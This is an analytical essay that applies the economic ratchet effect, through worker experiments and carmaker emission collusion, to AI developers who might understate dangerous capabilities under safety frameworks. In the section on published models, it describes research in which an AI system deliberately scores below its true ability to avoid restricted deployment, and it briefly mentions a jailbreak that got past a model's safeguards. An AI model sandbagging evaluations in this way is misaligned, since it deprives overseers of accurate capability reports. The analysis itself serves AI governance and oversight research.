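Participants in the game held back by choosing "low" on a screen, but *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) describes an experiment with an actual job. Its 229 participants at Texas Tech University, most of them of student age, stuffed envelopes for the alumni association in two ten-minute periods. One group earned 20 cents an envelope throughout and filled an average of 34.6 in the first period. A second group knew that anyone who filled more than 29 in the first period would earn only 10 cents an envelope in the second.

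The threat had a large effect. The second group averaged 29.4 envelopes, and 36% of them stopped at exactly 28 or 29, compared with 2% of the first group. A typical participant, who could fill 34 envelopes in the first period and about 44 in the second, would earn around $14.60 by stopping at 29 but $11.20 by working at full speed.

Cardella and Depew then judged people in groups of seven, cutting everyone's rate if four or more passed 29 envelopes. Each person had a reason to work at full speed and hope that the others would hold back, and average output rose to 33.5, not statistically different from the group without a threat. But when group members could talk privately for three minutes beforehand, 37% of participants stopped at 28 or 29. They could not check on each other afterwards, because they worked behind partitions and the experimenter counted the envelopes in private.

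Holding back also made people worse at the job. In the second period, the individually threatened group filled 39.8 envelopes on average. Some of them were on the lower rate by then, so Cardella and Depew added a group whose rate dropped to 10 cents regardless of output. That group filled 43.6 on average. They attribute the roughly 9% difference to lost practice.

No employer in Cardella and Depew's experiment learned anything from the output or chose new terms. The participants knew the threshold and the penalty from the start. Cardella and Depew call the result a ratchet effect, but staying below a fixed threshold to escape a known penalty is better called threshold avoidance, which can happen even if nobody ever tightens the terms. The experiment is a good measure of how readily people stop just short of such a threshold.

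The best evidence on workers who didn't know how their employer would respond comes from tree planters in Canada. In *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, Bellemare and Shearer (2014) had a manager tell his planters that he had not had time to inspect a new piece of land. He said he would start them at 16 cents a tree, the same rate as on a similar piece they had planted earlier. If they planted fewer trees in the first two or three days than they had on the earlier piece, he would raise the rate and backdate the increase. In fact, he had chosen the two pieces because they were equally hard to plant. The planters did not know they were in an experiment.

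On a job due to last five days, the 15 planters each planted 265 fewer trees a day than they had at a fixed rate, a drop of about 15% after allowing for the weather. On a ten-day job, where they would benefit from a higher rate for longer, eight planters each planted 571 fewer a day, nearly a third below their earlier average of 1,821 (Bellemare and Shearer give 30% in one place and 40% in another). After the rate was raised to 20 cents, output on the longer job recovered only to 1,649. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters did not want to show the manager that they had been misleading him. If so, a person who has understated what they can do has a reason to keep doing it after the original reason has gone. However, the samples were small, and the planters were trying to get a raise, which may feel different from protecting what one already has.

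*Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases* (Amouzou Agbe and Shearer, 2022) summarises a later experiment in which Shearer ran the reverse test. The firm set an unusually high rate and warned that it might come down. Planters held back only until the firm made the cut, which still left them above their normal rate. The theory predicts this, because after the cut they had nothing left to protect. The result also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that people work less when their pay falls, though that does happen. In Amouzou Agbe and Shearer's own experiment, planters whose rate fell below normal by 4 cents a tree planted about 6.5% fewer trees.

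The largest study, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023), found almost no sign that workers held back to keep their targets low. Warehouse staff at one company earned a bonus for speed relative to a target. For some of 1,294 new recruits, chosen at random, the company used their current speed to set later targets. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond estimated that workers who understood this would have slowed down by at least 5.5%, but the recruits actually slowed down by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, the slowdown was 1.0%.

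These workers did care about money, since output had risen by 12.5% when the company first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly pay. But most of them seem to have missed the connection between their current speed and their later targets. Abeler and colleagues later gave some of the same workers an online task. Under the warehouse's bonus formula, only 19% mentioned the connection when asked how best to work. Under a simplified version, 44% did, and they held back more. Those who spotted it online had also slowed down more in the warehouse. An incentive to hide therefore has little effect on people who don't notice it. This may also explain why an earlier laboratory test by Ananish Chaudhuri, which used a more complicated game, found little sign of the ratchet effect.

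### Firms that kept the rate fixed

Some employers have got full effort from piece workers for decades. *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 2000) cites the nineteenth-century English cotton-spinning industry and Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. Lincoln is known for keeping each piece rate fixed unless the way the job is done changes.

In the Lancashire cotton mills, employers and spinners negotiated printed lists of piece rates for each type of yarn and machine. Huberman (1995) reports in *When Piece Rates Work* that the two main lists, for the districts around Bolton and Oldham, set the pay of three-quarters of the county's spinners. Pay rose and fell by 5% to 10% with the state of trade, but the lists stayed in place. From about 1850, spinners worked harder and earned more, and the mill owners did not cut their rates in response.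 The industry was concentrated in a few towns where people moved less than they once had, so employers and workers could see who broke the agreement and punish them. In Fall River, Massachusetts, where spinners often moved between mills and trades, lists mattered less and rate cuts continued.

Carmichael and MacLeod conclude that output restriction is "inevitable in a competitive environment" and that firms can use piece rates to win cooperation only where competition is weak. They mean competition between employers for customers, which makes employers' promises harder to keep. In Huberman's account, a mill introduces a better machine and leaves the piece rate alone, and its spinners learn to produce more and earn more. A new mill, perhaps started by a former employee, then buys the same machine, teaches the same methods and sets a lower rate. The first mill has to cut its own rate to survive,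 whatever it promised. Charness and colleagues' finding seems to be the opposite because it concerns competition between employers for workers, which gives workers somewhere else to go.

### Carmakers and emission standards

Regulators of car emissions face a similar problem to the planner in the theoretical models. Dennis Yao's 1988 article *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* analyses it as a game between a regulator and an industry that has private knowledge of what its research could achieve. The prospect of a stricter standard gives the industry a reason to do less research as well as to conceal the results. Inspecting the laboratories might therefore uncover nothing, because the cleaner engine was never developed.

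Cardella and Depew suggest that a regulator could reduce the problem by judging the industry as a whole, as they did with groups of seven in their experiment. They thought companies were unlikely to cooperate to restrain innovation because of the risk of antitrust penalties. But antitrust authorities have twice accused major carmakers of doing so, and the second time the companies admitted it.

The first case began in January 1969, when the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and it described three occasions on which they had agreed to delay them:

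- In 1961, they put off fitting a device that captures fumes from the crankcase to cars sold outside California. They could have fitted it to 1962 models, and some manufacturers were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963.
- In late 1962 and 1963, they delayed an improved version of the same device.
- In early 1964, they agreed to try to hold off exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. Under pressure from the state, they fitted them to the 1966 models after all.

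No court decided whether this was true, because the companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything. The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. It barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricted the joint statements they could make to regulators about emission standards, and required them to license certain patents without charge.

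California's rules at the time worked much like a ratchet. State law made exhaust controls compulsory on new cars soon after a state board certified at least two workable devices, so evidence that controls were feasible triggered the requirement to install them. The carmakers' plan failed when the board certified four devices from independent manufacturers in June 1964. Within two months the carmakers announced they could have their own systems ready for the 1966 models.

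In July 2021, the European Commission decided that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche) had broken competition law between 2009 and 2014. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution. A car that uses more AdBlue can remove more nitrogen oxide, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The Commission found that the companies had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and had exchanged sensitive information. Each company then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

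All of the companies acknowledged their part in this and settled. The Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement.

The European case is weaker evidence of a ratchet than the American one. The Commission had to show that the companies had restricted competition, but not that they feared a stricter standard. Small tanks also save money and boot space, so companies that wanted to avoid competing on clean exhaust had enough reason to agree on them without that fear.

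### Why the carmakers acted together

Competition weakened the ratchet effect in the laboratory because an able worker could go to another owner, or because another worker might take her place. A carmaker that wants to sell in California cannot choose a different regulator there, but it does have competitors who must meet the same standard. If one of them fits a cleaner system, it can show the regulator what to demand from everyone. Any company that kept its own system secret has then gained nothing by it, and may have lost customers who wanted a cleaner car. A company with a technical lead may even welcome a stricter standard, because its rivals will have to spend more to meet it.

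A carmaker therefore benefits from holding back only if it expects the others to do the same, and an agreement gives it that assurance. The envelope stuffers were in a similar position when Cardella and Depew judged them as a group, and they worked at nearly full speed until they had a chance to talk. Some manufacturers were willing to fit the crankcase device in 1961, which suggests that the car industry would also have moved sooner without an agreement.

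Another reason the known cases involve collusion is that antitrust law punishes agreements, and investigators obtain the minutes and emails that prove them. A company that decides alone to shelve an invention has usually broken no law, so nobody investigates. The cases are good evidence that firms sometimes hold back together, but they can't show how often a firm does so alone.

In its better-known scandal, Volkswagen made cars that failed an existing emissions standard look cleaner than they were, whereas the ratchet effect leads a firm to look less capable than it is. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that recognised when a car was being officially tested. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted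 amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. When the Commission opened its investigation of the German carmakers in 2018, it said it had no indication that they had coordinated the use of such software.

### From workers and carmakers to AI companies

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and they have regular contact with each other. Six signed the White House accord, and several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 where companies share research on testing and safeguards. Such contact can be useful, as it was in the car industry, where the Commission did not object to some of the German companies' joint work, such as standardising the filler neck for AdBlue. But it also lets companies agree on how rigorously to test, and the envelope stuffers needed only three minutes to coordinate.

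AI companies may not need to coordinate, however. An emission standard binds every carmaker, but a frontier safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. If one developer reports that its model has crossed a threshold, it pays for the safeguards and its rivals do not. It can therefore gain by understating its model's abilities, whatever the others do. In this respect it is more like the envelope stuffers whom Cardella and Depew judged individually, the group that held back the most. Competition could strengthen this incentive, since a company with stricter filters may lose customers to one without them. If officials began to use one company's results to set rules for all, developers would be in the carmakers' position, and each would have less to gain from hiding a capability that a rival was about to reveal.

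The near-absence of an effect in the warehouse is weak evidence that AI companies would report honestly, because those workers overlooked an incentive inside a complicated bonus formula. AI companies wrote most of their thresholds themselves, and they employ people to work out the consequences of a test result. On the other hand, a worker can slow down alone, while a company that wants to understate a result may need the cooperation of its testers and managers, any of whom could object or go to the authorities. The planters and envelope stuffers also broke no law by working slowly, and most of them didn't have to say what they could do. The percentages in these studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers under-report.

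The carmakers had something different to hide from what AI developers have. They were holding back something the public wanted, and proof that they could provide it cheaply was an argument for a stricter rule. Proof that a model can help someone build a weapon is an argument for safeguards, but a regulator can't learn from it how much those safeguards would cost. A closer parallel to the carmakers would be a developer that found a cheap, effective safeguard and hid it for fear that regulators would make it compulsory.

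## Where the ratchet model fits AI safety thresholds and where it does not

A developer whose model does well on a dangerous-capability evaluation is in roughly the same position as the fast worker on her first day. Both know more about their own capacity than the party that sets their terms does, and both expect to deal with that party again. The table compares the other parts of the ratchet model with their nearest AI counterparts.

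| Ratchet model | AI counterpart | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Worker or firm | Developer | Well, although a developer's staff may disagree about what to report |
| Capacity, which only the worker knows | The best performance that full elicitation would bring out of the model | Partly, because the developer may not know it either |
| Output | The capability that the developer reports | Loosely, because the developer can report little and still sell the model |
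| Piece rate | Safeguards, delays and limits on who may use the model | Fairly well, though as a cost instead of a payment |
| Manager who sets the rate | A legislature, a regulator or the company itself | Best for a regulator |
| Rate cut after a good day | A lower threshold or costlier safeguards after a high result | Possible, but with few clear cases so far |

Safeguards correspond to the piece rate, though this is the least obvious pairing. A piece rate determines how much a worker earns from a given day's output. Safeguards affect how much a developer earns from a given model, because filters drive some customers away and preparing the safeguards delays the launch. If a rule-maker lowers the threshold, or requires more safeguards once a model reaches it, the same model earns the developer less, just as 15 pieces earn the worker less after a rate cut.

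The planner in Freixas and colleagues' model wants output, so it pays extra to make a productive firm produce openly. A safety regulator, however, wants an accurate report and would prefer that the dangerous capability did not exist. If it paid developers for high results, it would also be paying them to build dangerous models.

### The closest published models

No published paper appears to apply Tirole's models to developers and capability thresholds, so doing so here is an inference. Two papers from autumn 2026 come close, but in both, the AI system rather than the developer has something to hide.

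Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, worked out how far a system would understate its ability if a high score made its later deployment less likely. The system can score anything up to its true ability, but scoring lower reduces its payoff by half the square of the gap. The gap that maximizes its payoff is the product of four numbers: the weight on the future, the value of deployment, the chance that the score becomes public, and the amount by which each point of a public score reduces the chance of deployment. If these are 0.9, 100, 1 and 0.02, a system that could score 10 scores 8.2. If the score becomes public only half the time, it scores 9.1. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the system scores lower when the result is more likely to become public.

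Most of the algebra would still hold if a developer took the system's place. But Tian's designer announces the rule in advance and keeps to it, so what it learns from the score doesn't change the terms. Every system with reasonably high ability understates by the same 1.8 points, so anyone who knew the rule could add 1.8 to the score and recover the true ability. The ratchet problem starts when the designer can make that correction and then set new terms.

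*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited", so a strong system can fail a test on purpose but a weak one cannot fake a pass. This matters because Laffont and Tirole's proof that no payment schedule can make every type of firm reveal itself relied on firms being able to exaggerate. A developer can exaggerate in a press release, but it will struggle to produce a working cyberattack from a model that can't carry one out. If a rule-maker were willing to reward high test results at all, it could therefore make the rewards rise steeply without attracting many false results.

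Bergemann and colleagues also give an example in which a designer tests a system and uses the result to decide what to let it do. If more capable systems have aims closer to the designer's, the designer does as well as if it knew everything. If their aims are further from the designer's, testing is pointless, because the designer can do no better than give every system the same permissions. This outcome resembles pooling. A regulator that planned to restrict the most capable models hardest might face something similar. The designer in this example, like Tian's, commits to its rule beforehand.

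The order of moves in a model of AI regulation can also rule out a ratchet. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator first sets a minimum safety standard and the developer then chooses how safe and how capable to make its technology, so the regulator cannot use what it learns from those choices to change the standard.

Writers on AI policy have discussed the commitment problem, but without formal models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that companies will share sensitive safety information through an intermediary only if they trust that it "would not be used against them by an aggressive regulator". He meant the AI regulator or any neighbouring agency that could obtain the information. The involvement of other agencies makes commitment harder than in Tirole's models, which have a single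 regulator, because the agency that runs the tests cannot make promises for the others.

### Threshold avoidance and the ratchet

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction as its example of a capability threshold. A developer whose model comes close to such a threshold has a reason to stop testing early, or to interpret a doubtful result as below the threshold, even if the developer is certain that the threshold will never move. This is threshold avoidance, which is also what the envelope stuffers did when they stopped at 28 or 29.

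Developers can avoid a threshold without saying anything about what their models can do. Several laws apply only above a certain amount of computing power, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, pointed out that ambiguities in how to count it leave loopholes. A developer slightly over the limit could look for a counting method that puts it under. Casper and colleagues also wanted accounting rules that would not discourage companies from reducing risks, as a rule might if it counted computing power spent on making a model safer.

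A ratchet requires a rule-maker that responds to a report by making later terms worse for the developer. Threshold avoidance only requires a fixed line that the developer wants to stay below. Suppose a developer has reported that its model reached OpenAI's "High" level for biology and has added the safeguards. It then discovers that the model is more capable than it thought, though still well short of "Critical". Reporting this would trigger no further requirements, so threshold avoidance gives the developer no reason to withhold it. The developer would have a reason if it feared that officials would respond by lowering the "Critical" threshold or adding to the safeguards at "High".

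The two motives should also produce different patterns in reported results. A developer avoiding a threshold reports results that bunch just below it, whereas one that fears a ratchet may play down a capability at any level. If the rule-maker could commit to never changing the terms, the developer that feared a ratchet would report candidly. The one avoiding a threshold would keep under-reporting unless the safeguards became cheaper or more gradual.

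In ordinary speech, a ratchet is any rule that only gets stricter, which can be confused with the ratchet effect. Ball writes that American export controls on AI chips "ratcheted up" within about two years, from restricting China's access to a few products to regulating the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models. He attributes this mainly to chips reaching China by illicit and semi-legal routes. The government was reacting to evasion, and no exporter would have escaped the stricter rules by looking less capable.

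### Who could tighten the terms

A legislature is a poor fit for the factory manager's role. It acts slowly, and its members rarely see raw test results. A new law also applies to all covered developers, so the one whose report prompted it is at no disadvantage relative to the others.

Legislators have, however, used what companies volunteered. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company that promises a safeguard shows that the safeguard is feasible, and lawmakers may then require it of everyone. This would be a ratchet on promises, and a company that feared it would promise less while still reporting its test results honestly. Two leading developers now keep their legal obligations separate from their voluntary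 policies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for California's and the EU's rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise leaves legal requirements to other documents, to keep the policy focused on the company's most central measures. Separate documents would also make it easier to change voluntary promises without changing legal commitments, though neither company gives that as its reason.

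The model best fits a regulator that can revise the terms. Such a regulator deals with the same few developers repeatedly, sees results that the public does not, and can act within weeks. The director of the National Security Agency, who decides how capable at cyberattacks a model must be to count as "covered", could lower that threshold after an impressive result. There is no documented case of an official lowering a threshold because a developer had been candid. The directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026 applied to particular models from one company, and the federal framework agreed in August is secret.

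The ratchet model fits worst when the company sets its own rules, as it does for most existing thresholds. A manager cuts a piece rate because he keeps the difference, but a company that tightens its own policy bears the burden itself, so it has no comparable motive. If it finds its own rule too burdensome, it can change the rule, which is simpler than hiding a result.

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safety policy. The changelog in the July 2026 version lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The company added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for assisting state weapons programmes in 2025. But in 2024 it also turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not protect against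 sophisticated insiders, eight days before it applied that standard to Claude Opus 4. In July 2026 it clarified that a threshold for automated research does not apply if AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

Journalists and rivals will notice if a company changes its policy in public, and California requires large developers to justify material changes. A company that wants to avoid this scrutiny may prefer to interpret a result generously. Concealment may also happen within the company. Testers who want a launch to go ahead can understate a result to the board, which can tighten the company's rules in response to what it learns. This is closer to the factory case, where the foreman and the workers have the same employer.

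### A worked example

The following decision rule is only an illustration, with invented figures. Suppose a developer knows that its model has crossed a threshold. Reporting this will cost it K now, in safeguards and delay, and R later, because the rule-maker will use the report to tighten its terms. The developer gives the later cost a weight of δ. Reporting also brings a benefit, B, from being seen as capable. If the developer conceals the result, there is a chance q that someone finds out, and it then pays a penalty F. It conceals if

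K + δR > B + qF

The left side is what concealment saves and the right side is what it costs. If K = 30, R = 50, δ = 0.9, B = 20, q = 0.2 and F = 100, concealment saves 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 75 and costs 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, so the developer conceals.

If the rule-maker could promise not to use the report later, R would be 0. Concealment would then save only 30, and the developer would report. With these figures, the threshold alone does not cause concealment, but adding a ratchet with any R above about 11 does. With R at 50, the developer would conceal even if it gave later costs only a quarter of their full weight.

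A developer may conceal even without a ratchet. If K were 50 instead of 30, the developer would conceal with or without a later cost, since 50 already exceeds 40. An outsider who discovered the concealment could not infer from it alone that the developer had feared a ratchet.

Better detection can substitute for a promise. With R still at 50, concealment stops being worthwhile once q reaches 0.55, where both sides equal 75. This assumes that F covers every consequence of being caught. If a caught developer must also bear the costs of the safeguards and tighter terms it was trying to escape, concealment saves those costs only when it succeeds, and it stops being worthwhile at a q of about 0.31.

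Fines alone are unlikely to bring F to 100. If each unit is $1 million, California's maximum fine for a single violation is 1 unit, and even certain detection would raise the right side only to 21. The rest would have to come from lost customers, lost contracts, lawsuits or several violations at once.

### How a developer differs from a worker

**Lost output.** The fast worker lost $10 in pay on the first day by hiding her speed, but a developer can record a low score in biology and still sell the same model to the same customers at the same price. In Freixas and colleagues' model, a productive firm always hides when it loses little by hiding, so on this point a developer should be more inclined to conceal than a worker. The exception is a dangerous capability that customers want. For example, people who fix security flaws can use a model that finds them, so a developer that plays down this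 skill may lose sales.

A developer can also benefit from a model it never sells. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls models "hidden" if their dangerous capabilities go unreported or are overlooked by regulators, even if the models are large enough for the rules to cover. A company could use such a model for its own research, and few outsiders would be able to notice.

**False statements.** A developer that hides a capability usually has to make a false statement, because it has to publish a conclusion about its model. Anyone with access to the model can test that conclusion for as long as the model remains available. A worker who holds back makes no claim about how fast she could have worked, and nobody can check later. If the chance of exposure is 5% a month, the cumulative probability q passes 0.55 after 16 months. Developers often replace a model sooner than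 that, but transcripts and former employees remain as sources of evidence.

**Discovery after release.** Once millions of people use a model, some of them will find out what it can do. Rivals may too, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies have sometimes collaborated on testing. If officials are likely to learn of a capability anyway, reporting it causes less of the later tightening, so R shrinks. In the example, an 80% chance that they will learn of it reduces the expected later cost of reporting from 45 to 9. Concealment then saves 39 against a cost of 40, so the developer narrowly prefers to report. This argument is weaker for a model that the developer uses only internally. It is also weaker for biology than for hacking, because few users have a laboratory where they could test the model's advice.

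The firms in Tirole's model know their own capacity, but AI developers often don't know what their models can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of the time would miss important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of developers' published results, concluded that companies were underestimating their models because of weak elicitation, and that they shared too little for outsiders to tell by how much. Weak elicitation has innocent causes, such as limited time and immature methods, so a low reported result is poor evidence of concealment.

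A developer's incentives also change when it doesn't know whether its model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the law punishes developers for hiding a capability they know about, but not for honestly failing to find one. With R = 0, a developer that knows its model has crossed the threshold reports it, because concealment saves 30 and costs 40. A developer that only suspects this faces no penalty for not investigating. In each case where thorough testing would have found the capability, not testing saves the developer 30 and gives up only the benefit of 20, so it prefers not to look. It also avoids the expense of testing. A penalty for false reports can therefore make developers report what they find without giving them a reason to test more thoroughly.

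AI models keep improving, whereas the worker's speed is the same on both days. If a developer expects its next model to clearly cross the threshold, understating this one's abilities may only postpone the costs. With δ at 0.9, postponing a one-off cost of 75 by one period saves about 7.5, which is less than the expected penalty of 20. But some costs recur with each model, such as sales that a developer loses to a less restricted rival during the months when its model is the best available. Concealment avoids those costs entirely. How long a developer could gain from hiding a capability therefore depends partly on whether the main expense is building a safeguard or running it.

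### Clauses that depend on competitors

Later terms can also get easier, which none of these calculations allows for. A developer acts on the R it expects, and that expectation can change faster than the law. In early March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) described a trend away from restraint, with global summits turning towards commercial uses. A developer that expected this trend to continue would have set R close to zero. By the end of June, after the directive to Anthropic, it would probably have set R higher.

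Some companies' own policies allow for looser requirements. Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The argument is that strict safeguards on a company's own model protect the public very little if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

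In 2023, Anthropic initially allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this clause.

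OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Williams and colleagues quote the conditions under which OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's model. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model has reached the threshold without comparable safeguards, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

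The other clauses are looser. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others did. It removed that line in September but still allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond available tools, including models anyone can download. Amazon makes a similar comparison with public research and existing tools. Meta's threshold applies only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model".

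A clause of this kind can make a developer more candid. When K is 50 and R is 0, the developer conceals. If a rival's conduct lets it relax its safeguards and K falls to 30, it reports. It may even have to report to benefit from the clause, because it cannot explain why it is adjusting the safeguards for a dangerous model without admitting that it has one. The public is then better informed about the model, but the model has weaker safeguards.

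The clauses also give developers a reason to wait. Under a definition like Meta's, the first developer to release a model with a given capability crosses the threshold, while the next can argue that its model adds nothing new. Each developer would therefore rather a competitor went first, and one that expects a competitor to release a similar model within a few months may prolong its testing until then.

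Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker also give companies a reason to misjudge one another. To rely on such a clause honestly, a company must establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own would not add much to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. A company may overestimate a rival's model because of exaggerated publicity, or underestimate the rival's safeguards because some are secret. Either error would make it easier to justify cutting costs. A piece-rate worker has no comparable option, since she gains nothing by telling the manager that a coworker is fast.

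Even an accurate comparison with a rival's model may not justify weaker safeguards. Criminals may not know about the rival's model or may find it hard to use, and two models with different strengths may help them more than either would alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues also describe how standards could fall across the industry, either suddenly, when one company abandons a safeguard and the others follow, or through many small steps that each look harmless.

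Anthropic has since replaced its clause. In its rewritten policy of February 2026, it separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and explained that it could not commit to the recommendations alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix now lists three commitments that depend on competitors:

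- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
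- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here refers to the policy's threshold for automated research, so these commitments do not apply to every dangerous capability. They would still affect what a company has reason to hide. The first makes a clear lead a disadvantage because it obliges Anthropic to wait. A company in that position could avoid the delay by understating its own model's capabilities. It could also conclude that its lead over competitors is uncertain, which is easier to do in good faith because it knows less about them than about itself.

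The third commitment is the closest any of these policies comes to the carmakers' problem, because a company that reveals a cheap, effective safeguard changes what another company must try to do. The carmakers had a reason to keep quiet because the stricter standard would bind them too. Under this commitment, the extra work falls on Anthropic, while the competitor that published the safeguard has already paid for it. If more companies made the same promise, a developer with a good safeguard could raise its rivals' costs by publishing it.

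## Why a developer may prefer to show dangerous capability

A developer also sells the models it reports on, and buyers pay for capability. In Tirole's economic models, the firm has nobody to impress except the planner or regulator that sets its terms, so a reputation for high ability only costs it money later. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the opposite case, in which employers decide what to pay a manager based on his record.

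In Holmström's model, a manager's output each year is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. At the start, neither he nor employers know his ability. Employers see only his output, and because they compete for him, he earns what they expect him to produce. Suppose they attribute half of any unexpected output to ability. If he produces 10 units more than they expected, they raise their estimate of his ability by 5, and his pay next year rises by the value of 5 units. He therefore works harder than this year's pay would justify. Employers know that all managers do this and allow for it, so on average the extra effort doesn't raise their estimate of him. But if he eased off, he would look less able than he is. The pressure fades over the years as employers learn how good he is.

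Laffont and Tirole noted that Holmström's manager tries to prove he is efficient, while their own firm "may try to prove the contrary". They listed three assumptions behind the difference:

- In Holmström's model neither side knows the manager's ability, whereas their firm knows its own efficiency.
- Holmström's employers can see results but cannot write a contract that ties pay to them. The regulator's payments depend directly on the firm's costs.
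- Holmström's manager works in a competitive market that pays for past performance. The firm's opportunities elsewhere are the same whatever costs it achieves.

A developer is in both situations at once. With its customers, it is like Holmström's manager, because strong results win business from rivals and it may not fully know what its model can do. With a regulator that can tighten safeguards, it is like Laffont and Tirole's firm. A developer may also feel pressure to impress for longer than a manager does, because each new model's capabilities are unknown at first.

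### Two audiences

A developer would like to persuade customers that its model is powerful and officials that it is harmless. This is difficult to do openly, because officials can also see the claims it advertises to customers.

Anthropic had to address both audiences within a few days in June 2026. On 9 June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advertised the restricted version, Mythos 5, as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". On 12 June, the government issued the directive that took both versions offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

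Both statements may be true, because one concerned Mythos 5 with some of its safeguards lifted and the other concerned what somebody had got out of Fable 5. Still, Anthropic emphasised strong capabilities to its customers and ordinary ones to the government. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls about three weeks after the launch and that access began to return on 1 July. As far as Anthropic could tell, the jailbreak triggered the controls, not a test result it had reported, so the episode doesn't show that the government punished it for a high score.

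Advertising can keep a developer's reports to officials honest. A company that has told security firms its model is excellent at finding software flaws will struggle to tell a regulator that the model is mediocre at it. But this only works for skills the company wants to advertise.

### Which dangerous skills sell

The incentive to conceal should therefore vary with the kind of danger. In the worked example above, with the other figures unchanged, reporting becomes the better choice once the benefit of being seen as capable exceeds 55. A developer might well gain that much from a reputation for cybersecurity, but probably not from one for designing pathogens.

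| Dangerous capability | Who would pay for it | Expected concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and cyberattacks | Software companies and security teams | Low |
| Automating AI research | Business customers, investors and the developer itself | Low if the developer sells the model, higher if it keeps it |
| Help with biological weapons | Almost nobody | High |
| Any of these in a model used only inside the company | Nobody outside | High |

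In cybersecurity, the dangerous skill and the useful one are nearly the same, so a developer can't sell the useful one without revealing the dangerous one. The incentive is less clear for AI research. A developer has a reason to show that its models speed up its own work, because investors may pay a great deal for such a company. But if the speed-up is large, the company may prefer to keep the model to itself, and then it has no need to impress customers. Showing the capability would also reveal to rivals what is possible.

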